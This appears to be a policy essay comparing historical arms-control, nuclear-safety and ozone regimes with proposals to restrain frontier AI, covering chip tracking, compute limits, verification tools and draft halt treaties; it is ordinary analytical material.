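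The first senior scientist to reveal the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme defected in 1989. Another followed in 1992, the year President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the programme had existed. The Biological Weapons Convention had been in force for 14 years before the first defection, and its procedures had not detected the programme.

One of the defectors later said that Soviet officials had assumed the Americans were cheating too. In fact, the United States had ended its programme in 1969. In terms of the race game, the Soviet Union thought its rival was unlikely to be careful, and the convention gave it no way to find out it was wrong.

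Inspection would have been difficult, because much of the equipment that grows germs for weapons also makes vaccines. Governments spent years in the 1990s negotiating an inspection system, but the United States rejected it in 2001. Wasil and colleagues report that one concern was that inspections would expose companies' proprietary information, a concern that also limits outside evaluators at AI companies.

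The Chemical Weapons Convention has inspectors, but inspection did not prevent Syria from using chemical weapons again after it joined in 2013. The inspectors' findings did lead to the suspension of some of Syria's rights as a member.

### Nuclear parts and the Khan network

In 1974, India tested a nuclear device built partly with foreign technology it had acquired for peaceful purposes. The main supplier countries then agreed on lists of nuclear goods and conditions for exporting them. They aimed to keep countries seeking nuclear weapons from getting the goods needed to build them, much as the United States now tries to restrict access to AI chips.

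A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked for a contractor to a European company that enriched uranium in centrifuges, which spin uranium gas to concentrate the kind of uranium a bomb needs. He took centrifuge designs home to Pakistan in 1975. Pakistan then bought parts from firms in Europe and elsewhere, often before export lists covered them. It could probably build a bomb by the mid-1980s, and it tested several in 1998.

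From the late 1980s, Khan's network of engineers and traders sold the technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya. The network operated through several countries and had some parts made in places with weak export controls, including Malaysia. Wasil and colleagues recount that an exiled opposition group exposed Iran's secret enrichment work in 2002. International inspectors were already visiting Iran's declared sites but had missed it.

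Libya is the best evidence that limits on physical goods still helped. It began buying from Khan in the 1990s, spent tens of millions of dollars and received a design for a weapon. In October 2003 Western governments intercepted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. Libya gave up its programme two months later, still without a working enrichment plant. It had got the drawings easily, but thousands of precise machines were much harder to obtain and run.

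Export controls therefore mainly delayed nuclear programs. President Kennedy worried in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, and today nine do. Some of the difference is surely due to the controls, but many countries also had allies who promised to protect them, or decided that the weapons weren't worth building.

The lists also have to be updated as technology changes. The Wassenaar Arrangement, a later group that coordinates exports of arms and other sensitive technology, decides by consensus. According to Wasil and colleagues, Russia has been accused of blocking updates to the group's control lists.

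### The ozone treaty

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were cheap gases that manufacturers put in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. They also destroy the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet light. In 1985 governments signed a convention that, as Finke notes, committed them to research but not to cuts. Two years later they agreed on the Montreal Protocol, which required them to freeze CFC production and then halve it. They later tightened this to a full phase-out, by 1996 in richer countries and 2010 in poorer ones. Every member of the United Nations has joined, and countries have eliminated nearly 99% of the ozone-depleting substances that the protocol originally controlled.

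A small number of chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, and the American company DuPont alone made about a quarter. These companies were well placed to develop and sell the substitutes, so a ban threatened them less than it first seemed to. Countries that joined the Montreal Protocol could not trade CFCs with countries that stayed out, so staying out cut a country off from most of its suppliers and customers. Poorer countries got ten extra years to comply and a fund to pay their additional costs.

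The protocol also addressed an unusually easy problem. American officials estimated that the United States would gain from cutting its own CFCs even if no other country did, because of the skin cancers it would avoid. That put the US in the top range of the race game, where care is the better choice whatever a rival does.

Cheating has still occurred. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned gas, CFC-11, had been rising for several years, although official production was close to zero. Measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan helped them trace much of the increase to eastern China. Chinese authorities then acted against illegal producers, and emissions fell again. The scientists could detect the emissions by measuring the air, so they did not need access to the factories.

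### Comparing the six cases

The ratings below are rough judgements. The cost column shows how much the people who had to comply stood to lose by it.

| Case | Actors to control | Could outsiders see a breach? | Cost of complying | Independent inspection | Penalty | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care | About 180 companies | Yes, in federal emissions data | Moderate | None until 2005 | Expulsion, unused in its first decade | No fall in pollution due to the programme |
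| INPO | 26 utilities in 2010 | Mostly only inspectors and the regulator | Moderate | Every two years | Shutdown, dearer insurance | Safer plants, INPO's share unknown |
| Recombinant DNA moratorium | A few laboratories | Yes, on publication | Low | None | Lost grants and reputation | Kept for seven months |
| Nuclear export controls | Many states and suppliers | Often only after years | High for a state seeking a bomb | Partial | Sanctions, prosecution | Delay, with serious leaks |
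| Biological Weapons Convention | Any industrial state | Rarely | High for a state that wanted the weapons | None | None automatic | Huge secret programme |
| Montreal Protocol | A few large producers | Yes, in the atmosphere | Fairly low | Atmospheric monitoring | Loss of trade | Near-complete phase-out |

Restraint held best where it required little sacrifice (the moratorium and the ozone treaty) or where a regulator could close plants that did not comply (INPO). Visibility alone was not enough in the chemical industry, where anyone could look up a company's emissions but the association did nothing to members that failed to improve.

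### Where AI differs

AI is harder to restrain than CFCs in most of these respects, though it is easier to restrain than germs in some ways. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology and collects the objections to doing so. The objections are that AI has uses throughout the economy, it is digital and hard to detect, private companies do much of the research, experts disagree about the risks, and the technology is developing quickly and unpredictably. Hatz replies that comparing two different technologies can still be useful, because it can show that a successful policy would not transfer.

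Only a few companies can train the strongest AI models, fewer than the 26 utilities that INPO inspected, which seems to favour restraint. But AI models are easier to copy than reactors. Libya had drawings but no bomb because nuclear machines were much harder to copy than their designs. The weights of an AI model are more like a finished machine that anyone with enough chips can copy and run. Hatz also describes an argument by Toby Ord, who studied Soviet spying on the wartime Manhattan Project and concluded that key AI ideas would leak even from a laboratory with that level of security.

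AI development is easier to monitor than the work prohibited by the biological weapons ban, but harder to monitor than the production of chemicals restricted by the ozone treaty. Large data centres are easy to find, but outsiders cannot tell what runs inside them, just as they could not tell whether a Soviet institute was making vaccines or weapons.

Complying could also cost an AI developer far more than it cost DuPont. No substitute product would let a company give up its most capable models and keep its customers. Hatz cites several writers who contrast AI, a general-purpose technology, with nuclear weapons, a narrow military one. A government that limits AI may forgo new medicines and faster growth, which it would not lose by giving up a weapon. The biologists of 1974 gave up only a few months of work on two kinds of experiment, before their field had an industry to lose.

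INPO is the most attractive model for the evaluators that AI companies have begun to let in, but AI companies would face the same three problems in copying it that the commission foresaw for the oil industry. The commission warned that oil companies used more varied technology, worried about revealing secrets to competitors and feared antitrust claims. American utilities mostly served their own regions and had little to lose by lending an inspector to another utility, while an engineer on loan from OpenAI to Anthropic could learn secrets worth billions of dollars. Wasil and colleagues expect countries to accept more openness about AI only in proportion to how dangerous they think it is.

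The penalties are also weaker than the NRC's. The closest is the EU's power to shut a model out of its market. Under most American rules, a large developer would face a fine it could earn back within minutes or hours. Responsible Care's experience with certificates suggests that adding auditors to such a system may achieve little unless a bad report has consequences.

American chip controls resemble the ozone treaty's trade measures, but they offer Chinese developers no way out, whereas a country could escape the CFC trade ban by joining the treaty and accepting its limits. Hatz describes a proposal by Cullen O'Keefe, "Chips for Peace", that would come closer to the ozone model. Participating countries would regulate their own frontier developers, share the benefits of AI and restrict supplies to countries that stayed out.

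Finally, governments have less time to correct a weak first agreement on AI than they had with ozone. Finke contrasts the slow, roughly linear loss of ozone with the fast, exponential development of AI, and concludes that an AI agreement should impose limits from the start, while governments are still working out the conditions for relaxing them. Governments took nine years to get from the first ozone protocol to the end of most CFC production in rich countries, which is almost as long as the time between the transformer's introduction in June 2017 and December 2026.

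### What six cases cannot prove

These cases are a poor sample because they are famous. Historians write more about dramatic failures and surprising successes than about agreements that worked moderately well, and violations that nobody discovered are missing. If the Soviet scientists had not left the country, the table might list the Biological Weapons Convention as a success.

Six cases are also too few to separate the effects of the five conditions in the table. Even if each condition is simply present or absent, there are 32 possible combinations, and six cases can cover at most six. The ozone treaty had few producers, cheap substitutes, visible violations and trade penalties all at once, so it cannot show which of these an AI agreement could succeed without.

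Responsible Care showed that companies can join a safety programme and improve no faster than those outside it. This lesson deserves more weight than those from the other five cases because only Responsible Care had a large comparison group of companies that did not take part. But it comes from one industry in one country, and a chemical company that cut its pollution slowly did not have to fear that a rival would use the time to build something far more powerful.

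## Could verified limits agreed between governments close the gaps?

Scientists could catch illegal CFC producers by measuring the air, but no equivalent exists yet for AI. Several proposals aim to provide one through verification, which means independently checking whether a party is keeping to a limit it accepted. Verification would reassure rivals and also strengthen existing tools. Governments could enforce export controls better if chips could reliably report their location, and compute thresholds better if regulators didn't have to rely on developers' own figures.

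### How ready the tools are

In April 2026 Ansari rated 20 hardware mechanisms by how close each was to practical use. The table simplifies nine of the ratings. "Near-term" means a mechanism needs engineering but no new science, and "needs research" means it has no working prototype.

| Mechanism | What it could show or do | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud companies' billing and usage records | Who rented how many chips, and for how long | Ready now |
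| Monitoring of power and heat | That a large data centre exists | Ready now, but coarse |
| Physical inspection | What a building contains on the day | Ready now |
| Chip registry | Who owns each chip | Near-term |
| Location checks by software | Roughly where a chip is | Near-term |
| Identity checks on cloud customers | Who is behind a rental | Near-term |
| Tamper-resistant metering on chips | How much computation a chip has done | Needs research |
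| Proof of training | That a model came from the declared training run | Needs research |
| Joint cryptographic approval | Stop a training run unless several governments agree | Speculative |

A registry would assign each advanced chip an identity at the factory and record each change of owner until the chip is destroyed. Fewer than two dozen plants could make such chips in 2023, so registering new chips looks manageable. Registering the millions already in use is harder because someone must find them first.

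Location checks use the speed of light to limit how far away a chip can be. A server at a known place sends a signal to the chip, the chip replies with proof of its identity, and the server times the exchange. Light travels 300 km in a millisecond, so if the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the signal covered at most 3,000 km there and back, and the chip is no more than 1,500 km away. If the server is in Kuala Lumpur, a chip that replies that quickly cannot be in mainland China, which is about 2,000 km away. A slow reply doesn't show that the chip is far away, since a congested network could cause the same delay.

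Ansari cites an estimate that a few dozen servers, costing under $1 million over several years, could run such a system. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports that CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, puts its accuracy at about 20 miles at best. That is enough to tell Malaysia from China but not to lead an inspector to the right building, because a circle of that radius covers about 1,250 square miles.

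Cloud companies would check customers much as banks do, by finding out who is renting their chips, who owns that business and what it wants the chips for. They already record much of the other useful information, such as chip-hours and network traffic, for billing. To catch a customer who spreads work over several cloud companies, they would have to share records, which privacy law complicates. These checks would not cover a company or government that owns its chips.

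Large data centres are the easiest to find. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) think that a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents is hard to hide and that intelligence agencies could probably locate one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. The uncertain range matters because, at the speeds assumed earlier for GPT-4, 1,000 hidden H100s could train a model of that size in about 20 months.

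Methods for verifying what chips were used for are much less advanced. Nvidia's H100 already counts its operations, but Nvidia's engineers designed the counters to find faults, not to give a distrustful foreign government reliable proof. Ansari cites an estimate that chipmakers would need 18 months to 4 years to develop proper metering, and that it would take another 4 years to spread widely enough. A project that began in 2026 would therefore finish between about 2031 and 2034. Power use can already be monitored, but it is ambiguous because a climate simulation's power use can look much like a training run's. Ansari knows of no published study of how often such monitoring would raise false alarms.

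The mechanisms a treaty needs most are the least mature. Ansari also expects determined opponents, of which governments are the most capable, to attack any mechanism built into hardware. Ansari therefore proposes a modest standard, under which chips need not be tamper-proof as long as tampering costs companies more than compliance does and leaves traces that inspectors can find if a government tries it. This standard is sensible, but it only works if inspectors have access.

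### Congress and Nvidia turn to tracking

The United States is likely to adopt some of these checks without waiting for a treaty. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that on 3 December 2026 congressional leaders gave three chip bills the last approval they needed to go into the annual defence bill. Congress had not yet voted on the final version, but all three will probably become law because Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

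The version of the Chip Security Act that a House committee approved would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad. It would also require chipmakers to report credible information about diversion, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales to China of chips in the class of Nvidia's Blackwell for at least 18 months. It would also restrict Chinese companies' remote use of chips abroad, which might settle some of the legal doubts about the November rule. The Match Act would press allied countries to tighten their controls on chipmaking equipment. The Trump administration was discussing the bills with lawmakers in November but had not endorsed them, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China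 export controls in defense bill* (2026).

Nvidia has changed its position too. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2025 that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", but Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* cited several investigations that suggested otherwise. An industry group that includes Nvidia had called chip tracking untested and possibly infeasible. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*).

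The software already covers more than 100,000 chips, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). That is about 0.5% of the 20 million AI chips that the largest designers had shipped by late 2025. Nvidia has not announced when the requirement will start or exactly how it will verify locations. The data also go to Nvidia, which earns money from the customers it would be checking. TecnoAndroid also points out that knowing where a chip is doesn't mean knowing who is using it.

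China has not agreed to any of this, and none of it limits what an American company may train. Governments could later use the same records and location checks to enforce a limit both sides accepted, though China might not trust a system run by an American company.

### Chips are easier to count than ideas

Inspectors who find a large data centre still cannot easily tell how its chips are being used. A company can use the same chips to answer customers' questions in the morning and test a new training method in the evening. A research idea is even harder to detect, because it may exist only in somebody's head or in a few lines of code.

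A limit on compute leaves developers free to find ways of doing more with it. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) examines how governments could check compliance with a ban on the most dangerous research. Scher works at MIRI, an institute that supports a halt, and helped write the 2025 draft agreement, but acknowledges the difficulties. Scher cites an analysis by Peter Barnett, which found that around half of the algorithmic innovations in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, took fewer than eight H100-equivalents, or about one server, to develop. Scher knows of no method that could find every cluster of that size in the world.

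Two things make the task less difficult. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers eventually need to use more chips, and larger numbers of chips are easier to detect. Also, perhaps only thousands or tens of thousands of people can advance the frontier. Scher guesses that if governments criminalized the work, the total effort going into it would fall to between 1% and 10% of its former level, but calls that figure speculative.

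Scher catalogues 28 ways to check or support such a ban. Governments could start with several of them almost immediately:

- protected channels and rewards for whistleblowers
- interviews with researchers
- ordinary intelligence work
- signed statements from employees that no forbidden research is under way

The US Securities and Exchange Commission offers a good model for rewarding informants. It gives them 10% to 30% of the money it collects from offenders, and has paid out over $2 billion since 2010. Signed statements take little effort but would not stop a competent adversary.

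Scher prefers automated checks for companies that declare themselves. An AI system could read a company's code and report only suspected violations, which would keep trade secrets away from foreign inspectors. The inspectors would have to be sure that the system saw all the relevant code and that nobody had tricked it. They could also examine training runs on large monitored clusters for unfamiliar methods. A small secret laboratory might discover a better algorithm but would struggle to use it on those clusters.

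Secret data centres are the hardest problem, and automating AI research would make them harder to find. Defectors exposed the Soviet biological weapons programme, and Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence work to be the best ways of finding a hidden AI project. But if AI systems come to do most of the research, a secret project will need chips and very few people, so hardly anyone could defect. Scher is unsure how easy such a ban would be to verify, which seems right. Governments could probably detect a research programme with hundreds of staff, but they might well miss a dozen people with a capable model and a few servers.

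### A draft treaty with inspectors

The 2025 draft by Scher and colleagues is the most detailed proposal for a halt. It would stop the development of superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than people at all mental tasks, until the risks were under control, which they think could take decades. People could keep using existing AI systems.

| Activity | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Training a new model with more than 10^24 FLOP | Forbidden |
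| Training a new model with 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Needs approval and monitoring |
| Training a new model with less than 10^22 FLOP | Free |
| Further training of an older model with more than 10^23 FLOP | Forbidden |
| Keeping a cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents | Only in a declared and monitored facility |

The ban would begin at 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the EU's compute threshold. GPT-4's training used about 21 times as much compute as the ban would allow. The draft matches its cluster limit to its training limits. Sixteen H100s running at half their peak 8-bit speed perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second, so they would take a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few private individuals.

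The United States and China would lead the agreement. Countries would have 120 days to move all larger clusters into declared facilities. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve each medium-sized training run in writing, and developers could use only methods on an approved list. A country would have to open a suspected site within 24 hours of a formal demand, up to 20 times a year.

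Punishment for violations would begin with measures such as sanctions and visa bans. If those failed, a member could sabotage the offender's systems, seize its chips or, as a last resort, destroy them by military force. Members could also use these measures against countries that had never signed.

Under the draft treaty, the United States and China could each veto a surprise inspection of their own territory, which is a serious weakness. Such inspections need the consensus of an Executive Council, and the two countries are at first its only members. The draft partly makes up for this by letting both countries keep their own intelligence efforts and giving them all the data that the treaty's technical body collects. But a country can easily dismiss a rival's intelligence as propaganda. The Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, gives a country no right to refuse a surprise inspection,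 though no member has ever requested one.

### Efficiency gains during a halt

Scher and colleagues assume that without restrictions on research, the compute needed for a given capability would fall by a factor of three each year. If the cap stayed at 10^24 FLOP, legal training runs would therefore produce steadily more capable models. The next table shows how much compute those models would have needed when the halt began.

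| Pace of efficiency gains | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Full pace, threefold a year | 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP | 5.9 × 10^28 FLOP |
| Half the pace | 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP | 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP |
| A tenth of the pace | 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP | 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP |

If progress continued at full pace, after five years the cap would allow a single model equivalent to more than ten GPT-4 training runs. At a tenth of that pace, ten years of the halt would bring only one ordinary year of progress. This is why the draft restricts research as well as compute. Nobody knows how much a real ban would slow progress, because cutting research effort by 90% might not cut progress by 90%. The remaining researchers might be the best ones, or they might have AI systems to help them.

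The treaty's technical body could lower the limits as methods improved, but a change would lapse after 30 days unless both leading countries approved it. Lower limits would also be harder to enforce. If methods improved at the full pace, after three years a little over half of one H100 could do what had taken a cluster of 16, and inspectors would soon have to inspect ordinary computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that inspecting them is possible and think it would be wrong to try.

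Progress can also come in jumps. One estimate is that the transformer alone saved as much compute as about two years of normal progress, and a new kind of AI might need far fewer chips. Governments would have little warning that such a jump had made their limits out of date.

Scher and colleagues designed their November 2025 draft to prevent the training of dangerous models. They say that governments would need more intrusive controls on running models if systems that could largely automate AI research already existed. In September 2026, Amodei wrote that AI systems were doing more and more of the work of building their successors. A halt that began in 2027 might therefore already need these more intrusive controls.

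### The right to leave

States rarely sign an important security treaty that they can never leave. Finke examined eight agreements on weapons and the environment. Most let a member withdraw after giving notice, often on the condition that "extraordinary events" threaten its supreme interests. The United States used such a clause to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear bomb three years later.

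Even a small yearly chance that a country withdraws adds up over a long halt. Suppose ten countries join and each has a 1% chance of withdrawing in any year, independently of the others. The chance that all ten are still members is 61% after five years (0.99^50) and 13% after twenty (0.99^200). In practice, withdrawals would probably cluster because countries would copy each other.

How quickly a country could return to racing depends on how many chips it still has. At 400 trillion operations a second each, 100,000 H100s would reach the draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP in about seven hours and GPT-4's training compute in six days. A notice period gives other members time to respond before such training starts.

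The two proposals treat withdrawal differently. Scher and colleagues would require 12 months' notice, during which the departing country would have to give up or permanently disable its large clusters and chipmaking equipment. Other members could still attack its AI facilities afterwards if it tried to build superintelligence. Finke recommends only four months, roughly the fastest anyone has built a frontier data centre. Finke worries that an outsider might suddenly catch up while the members were still bound by their limits. If no outsider could do so, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause.

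The 12-month version may be less safe than it looks, because a government that believes its supreme interests are at stake is unlikely to hand over its most valuable machines before it leaves. It might refuse to sign in the first place, or stay in and cheat. No country has ever formally withdrawn from the Biological Weapons Convention, and the Soviet Union didn't need to, because it could break the rules in secret. When a government leaves openly, the others at least know what is happening.

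Finke would also have the agreement end after five years unless its members had agreed on conditions for relaxing the limits or extended the agreement by two years. A new organisation would work out those conditions during the five years, and they would have to cover AI systems that escape human control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. A short term makes it easier for governments to join, but developers who expected the limits to expire could use the time to prepare. If training costs kept falling at the rates used earlier for GPT-4, the same budget would go nearly 1,000 times as far when the limits ended as when they began.

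### Is anything less than an enforced halt enough?

Scher and colleagues think verified limits agreed between governments would not close the gaps. They estimate that a Chinese company would catch up about six months into a pause by the United States alone. A joint American and Chinese halt without worldwide enforcement would last longer, but they expect another country to catch up within perhaps a couple of years. They treat superintelligence as an extreme version of the polio problem, in which one failure anywhere undoes everyone else's precautions. Because nobody can predict how large a training run must be to produce a dangerous system, they would stop well before that point. If they are right, partial compliance would at best delay the development of such a system.

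The main difficulty is getting governments to sign. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will does not exist, and that their plan would mean giving up useful AI systems and the American lead. Governments also have more reasons to stay out of a treaty this strict, as Barrett found with climate agreements. A weaker agreement could do more good than a complete one if the United States and China would join only the weaker one.

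This supports starting with partial controls and expanding them over time. Ansari suggests adapting chips' existing counters for domestic use, where companies mostly cooperate, while engineers develop stronger devices for treaties. Finke imagines raising a compute limit in steps as members meet agreed safety conditions. Scher and colleagues themselves describe reaching their treaty in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building measures. Registries and trained inspectors take years to create and would be useful under any of these plans.

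Supporters of a halt answer that delay makes the job harder. More chips spread around the world each year, governments may build secret facilities, and better algorithms shrink the clusters that inspectors have to find. Ansari partly agrees, because hardware controls depend on a handful of companies making the best chips, and China is working hard to change that. These are good reasons to start soon, but they are weak objections to starting small, since the full system is not ready and nobody has agreed to it.

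### Surveillance, concentrated power and war

Some critics worry about the controls themselves. The internet governance scholar Milton Mueller, whom Ansari cites, argues that AI computing is just distributed computing, so governing it as a general capability would require total control over computing infrastructure. Scher's list includes monitoring software on researchers' computers, lie detectors and sting operations, and Scher warns that a government could misuse such powers for political repression or to suppress legitimate research.

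Control over chips would also give a few states power over the rest. Other countries would find it hard to accept a device that let the US government switch off chips on their territory, whatever their own governments thought about AI safety. Requiring the consent of several governments would help, but nobody has worked out such a proposal in detail. Countries with few data centres would have little influence in any case.

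Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is worse. They argue that if a private company builds a superintelligence that it can control, between one and ten people could end up with unrivalled power. A halt would leave time to build institutions first, and narrow legal powers and control shared among several countries would reduce the risk of abuse. The comparison is fair if superintelligence is close and somebody could control it. But they doubt that anyone could, so this part of their case mostly addresses people who disagree with them about the main danger. Their draft also gives the decisive votes to two governments, one of which runs a one-party state.

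The most serious objection is that enforcement could lead to war. As precedents, the draft cites the sabotage of Iran's centrifuges, the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran in 2025 and the bombing of Iraq in 1998. Neither country had nuclear weapons. North Korea, which built them, faced sanctions and kept them. A threat to strike a data centre in China or the United States would be either hard to believe or extremely dangerous. Scher and colleagues answer that written rules make such a threat clearer and limit what a country may attack, and their draft has members promise not to retaliate against a measured strike. Few governments would feel bound by that promise after being attacked.

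The threat is more credible against a small country or a private group, so the draft would probably enforce its limits best on the actors least able to build superintelligence. Compliance by the two leading powers would depend mostly on each believing that the race was too dangerous to win.

### The UN's call and the two leading powers

On 23 November 2026, at an AI safety summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked governments to develop a multilateral framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent and credible oversight. He also called for more openness about serious incidents and near misses (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). The next day he told the Security Council that countries should agree on common baselines for frontier AI systems and common methods to evaluate and verify risks (Xinhua, *UN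 chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026).

His proposal is much closer to partial controls that grow over time than to a halt. In these speeches he proposed no limit on training and no penalty for ignoring the framework, and he called for a legally binding treaty only on autonomous weapons. He has little time to pursue the proposal because his term ends this month. He plans to urge his successor to make sure AI is properly regulated, according to Digi24's *Șeful ONU cere un mecanism internațional pentru controlul riscurilor inteligenței artificiale*.

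Digi24 expects the rivalry between the United States and China to make any global framework difficult, and sees little willingness among American regulators to impose firm limits. That fits President Trump's opposition in September to a slowdown and his preference for a voluntary accord. China's view of binding limits is harder to judge. The *Global Times* attacked Amodei's plan, but that plan would have kept the chip controls in place, so the attack is weak evidence of how Beijing would respond to an American offer of equal limits with inspectors on both sides.
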